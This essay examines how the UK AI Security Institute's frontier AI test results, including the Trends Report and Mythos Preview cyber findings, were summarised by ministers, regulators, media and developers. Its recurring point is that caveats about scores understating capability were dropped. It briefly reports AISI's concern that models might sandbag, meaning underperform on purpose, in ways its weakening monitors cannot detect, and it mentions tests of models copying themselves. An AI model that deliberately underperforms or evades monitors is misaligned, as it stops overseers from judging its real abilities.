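AISI gave the general warning in the introduction and appendix, and added in the cyber section that tests without a purpose-built scaffold may underestimate the "true ceiling" of cyber capability. The warning is not in the executive summary, the part a busy reader is most likely to see. For example, the summary gives a 50% success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks without giving a token limit or suggesting that the rate could be higher.

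On 18 December 2025, the UK government published a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, and a set of questions and answers, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The AI Security Institute wrote its own short version of the report, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trade association techUK summarised the report for its members in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

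| Document | Warning that scores may be too low? | Other cautions about the results |
|---|---|---|
| Trends Report: introduction, cyber section and appendix | Yes | Tests may not reflect real use; the report is not a forecast |
| Trends Report: executive summary | No | None about the test methods |
| Press release | No | These are controlled tests, not a forecast or an assessment of real-world risk |
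| Factsheet | No | None |
| Five key findings | No | Success in a test may not carry over to real use; trends may not continue |
| techUK's summary | No | Models are unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions; sandbagging may become harder to detect |

The UK government wrote in its press release that the report shows "precisely what the most advanced AI systems can actually do". Scores that may be too low can't show this precisely. The press release includes a paragraph on the report's limits, which would have been an obvious place to warn that the scores may understate capability.

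The government also changed two of the findings in its press release. AISI had reported no evidence so far of models sandbagging or trying to copy themselves without being told to, but added that models might be sandbagging in ways its monitors could not detect. These monitors had become less accurate when AISI tested a larger model on a more complex task. The government wrote instead that no models in the tests "showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". It therefore treated a lack of evidence as proof that nothing happened, and its claim covered more kinds of behaviour than AISI had described.

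The other change is smaller. AISI wrote that a model had completed cyber tasks that typically require more than 10 years of human experience, but the press release said "up to 10 years", which makes the tasks sound easier and the model less capable.

In the factsheet, which contains no scores, the UK government describes the report as an authoritative picture of what AI systems "can and cannot currently do". Supporting the word "cannot" would require an upper limit on the models' abilities, which AISI did not claim to have. For instance, AISI wrote that models struggled to design plasmids (small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. This describes how models performed in AISI's setup, and a better scaffold might have produced a different result.

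A finding that models cannot do something can also go out of date quickly. AISI reported in December 2025 that models still struggled with realistic multi-step cyber attacks. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack.

According to the factsheet, the findings will inform policy decisions and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the caveat more than a member of the public who wants to know whether AI is improving.

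In the five key findings, the institute warned only against reading too much into a success. For example, it said that a perfect score on its self-replication tests would not prove that a model could copy itself across the internet, or that it would try. Readers could find the warning against reading too much into a failure by following a link to the full report.

Other organisations relied on these documents or made similar omissions. techUK went through the report section by section, with page numbers, but left out the warning. It did mention that better scaffolds consistently raise cyber scores, so an attentive reader could infer that a score from a simple scaffold may be too low. Greenberg's *AI Security Institute Reveals Capabilities of Advanced AI* opened with the text of the press release almost word for word, and Computer Weekly repeated the release's description of the report as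 "clear, evidence-based". *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, kept AISI's statement that there was not yet evidence of spontaneous sandbagging, but introduced it with the word "fortunately". This is more reassuring than AISI's evidence justifies, because its monitors were weak.

### The Mythos Preview results

In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, AISI made its results harder to misread by stating its conclusion as a minimum and leaving open whether the model could attack well-defended networks.

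On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that Mythos Preview was "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before. The following week, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services that, according to AISI, the model was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. AISI had used neither "substantially" nor "incrementally" in its report. It had found continued improvement on short, separate challenges and significant improvement on long attacks, so each description fits part of the results. A telecoms company that received both letters would have struggled to tell how large the improvement was.

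Kendall and Jarvis also wrote that, in AISI's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's February estimate, published in May, covered only narrow cyber tasks and gave a doubling time of 4.7 months at an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens per task. The ministers left out the kind of task, the success rate and the token limit, and gave a faster rate, which implies eightfold growth in a year instead of roughly sixfold. The four-month figure may take account of Mythos Preview, since AISI obtained the same figure from METR's software data when it included that model.

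Leaving out the token limit probably did little harm here. The ministers wanted companies to improve their defences, and that advice is only stronger if models could do more with a larger token budget. The omission would be much more serious in a letter telling companies they had nothing to worry about.

News outlets differed in how they reported what AISI had been unable to test. The opening summary of Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* states that AISI found the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", although AISI had not tested it on such networks. The article later quotes AISI's own statement, but a reader who stopped after the summary would think AISI had shown that the model couldn't do this. The article also doesn't mention the token budget or that AISI expected a larger one to improve performance.

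Two other outlets kept the uncertainty. Quinn reported in DIGIT that AISI could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* lists the lack of active defenders among its key points and treats the question as open.

Later in the year, AISI devoted a post to the warning, and reporters put it in their headlines. MLex led with the risk that cheaper tests understate the danger. The Decoder's headline was *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*, which is slightly stronger than AISI's statement that tests with a fixed budget "can" systematically underestimate agents. The Decoder's article also mentions the healthcare questions on which extra compute made no difference.

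### What Parliament has heard

Ministers have mostly cited the institute's work as evidence that AI is advancing quickly or that the government is prepared. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from October 2025, the AI minister reported a clear upward trend in capabilities over the previous 18 months (Narayan, 2025). The trend could be real even if every score was too low, but its speed would be less certain.

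In January 2026, the House of Lords debated whether to seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* records that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath quoted the Trends Report's description of a worst case, a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He did not quote AISI's remark, two sentences later, that this outcome was uncertain. The minister replied that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that its testing was making models safer. The number of models tested does not indicate how hard the institute tried to bring out the best performance of each one.

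A House of Lords Library briefing for another debate that month makes the firmest claim about what AI systems cannot do. It says experts agree that AI systems cannot currently undermine human control. It bases this on the International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by 30 countries, rather than on the institute's tests. It then cites the Trends Report to add that some of the necessary capabilities are improving. The briefing explains that models might hide their abilities in tests, but does not mention that AISI thought it might be underestimating those abilities for more ordinary reasons.

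None of these statements treats a model's failure on an AISI test as proof that it lacks an ability. A minister came closer to an unsupported reassurance in the Lords on 16 June 2026, in an exchange about Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister saying that many basic security measures "will inhibit the effectiveness of these new models". This is sensible general advice, and "inhibit" is weaker than "stop". But AISI's April results came from undefended ranges, so they couldn't show how much such measures would help. The minister may have had other evidence.

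Regulators are another audience for the results. In a separate Hansard exchange titled *Superintelligent AI*, a minister told peers that existing regulators "will be informed by the AISI findings". Ofcom's letter shows how the strength of a finding can change when a regulator passes it on.

The government already has standard phrases for expressing uncertainty about cyber threats. In April 2026, Jarvis answered a written question (*Cybercrime*, 2026) by citing the National Cyber Security Centre's judgement that attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI. British intelligence analysts use such phrases for set ranges of probability. Ministers have no comparable phrase for saying that a score they quote from the institute is a minimum.

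### Developers and private briefings

Developers can also pass on the institute's findings in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has about two pages on external testing among its autonomy evaluations. Readers depend on the developer to repeat the token limit and the evaluators' cautions for any outside result in a system card. McFadyen and colleagues checked developers' reports and other sources and found that published results often don't state a token limit. A system card can include this kind of caveat, since OpenAI called its own safety tests a lower bound on potential risks in the o1 card.

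Ministers may know much more than has been published. The AI Security Institute wrote that before the Trends Report it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. When an MP asked which developers had given the institute early access to their latest models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested.

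The ministers' open letter of April 2026 gives a doubling time that probably came directly from AISI, because the institute described its February estimate as internal and did not publish it until May. The letter omits the token limit and the reasons for it. Either the ministers or their officials left these details out, or AISI had already done so when it supplied the figure. Outsiders can't tell which, because the government does not publish AISI's briefings to ministers.

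### Do caveats reduce trust?

A press officer might leave out a caveat for fear that readers will stop trusting the figures. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether this fear is justified. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Some participants read a figure, such as the number of people out of work, on its own, while others read it with a numerical range or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

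Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. It fell mostly among those who read about the uncertainty in words, while a numerical range had little effect.

Numbers also help readers interpret climate reports. Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that contained phrases such as "very likely". Readers took these phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave a numerical range beside the phrase. AISI's statement that it "may generally underestimate" capabilities is vaguer than "very likely", so readers could take it to mean an underestimate of 2 percentage points or 50.

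Caveats can make a message less persuasive. In two experiments with British participants, Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that disclosed uncertainties. Readers trusted the balanced message about vaccines as much as the persuasive one, and the balanced message about nuclear power more. But readers of the persuasive message about nuclear power were more supportive of building it. A government that wants companies to improve their security may therefore prefer a simple warning, even if a fuller one would be just as credible.

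These experiments don't settle how AISI should write its caveat. They mostly concerned familiar subjects, and in the study by van der Bles and colleagues the true figure could be higher or lower than the one reported, whereas AISI warns only that capability may be higher than its scores show. AISI can't give a range because it doesn't know how far its scores fall below the models' full capability. It could, however, always state the token limit, which is an exact number.

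### How much fits in a summary?

There are good reasons to keep summaries short. The press release's main message, that AI systems are improving quickly, doesn't depend on how far each score falls below what the system can do. Most readers don't know what a token is, and a longer list of cautions might confuse them, since small budgets can make scores understate a system's capability while undefended networks can make scores overstate it.

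But a fair summary would include both cautions or neither, because giving only one misleadingly suggests that any error is in that direction. The government and the institute have generally kept the caution that models may be less capable than their scores suggest and dropped the one that they may be more capable.

Including both need not take much space. In its May 2026 post, AISI explained one time-horizon result in full in a 42-word sentence, including the token limit, the success rate and the kind of task. A summary of the first Mythos Preview test could be about as long: "The model completed this simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, using up to 100 million tokens each time. A larger budget would probably improve its results. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack could be harder."

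The cost of an attempt, such as the $10 average in AISI's March 2026 study, would mean more to a general audience than the number of tokens. If a summary gave the cost, officials could see whether a criminal group could easily outspend the evaluators, although the figure would go out of date as prices fell.

This much detail matters most for claims that models failed, that they cannot do something or that one model is weaker than another, because a larger budget could change all three conclusions. A statement that a model succeeded at a task needs less detail, provided the reader knows what the task was. In its July 2026 post, AISI distinguished between "a number that informs a decision and one that quietly misleads it", and named policymakers among those who depend on such numbers.

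The institute could test which wording conveys the caveat best. It already runs large randomised trials with members of the public, and it plans further editions of the Trends Report. Before the next edition, it could give one group of officials an executive summary with the token limit and the direction of error beside each score, and give another group a summary without them. It could then ask both groups what a model's failure on a test shows, and whether they would rely on that failure to approve a release.
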